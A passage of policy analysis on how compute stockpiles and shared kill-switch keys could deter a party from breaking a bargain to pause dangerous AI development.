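The remaining penalty for B if it breaks the bargain is that A would race too. If A had 156 million H100-equivalents and B had 2.5 million, B would probably lose, and knowing this could keep B in the bargain long after it had enough compute to build dangerous models. But if A had used the agreement to slow down and kept its stock at 10 million, B would have a quarter of A's compute instead of less than a fiftieth. To keep this deterrent while pausing its research, A would need enough chips ready to resume. It could use them to run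 models for hospitals and businesses in the meantime, as long as the chips had the fast connections that training requires.

Some proposals would replace these threats with physical control. Finke describes schemes in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke assumes no such system will be in place. If one were, A could stop a breach even after B was no longer short of compute, but B would have to accept a second switch like the American one, this time over its own chips. B would presumably agree only if it held a key to A's.
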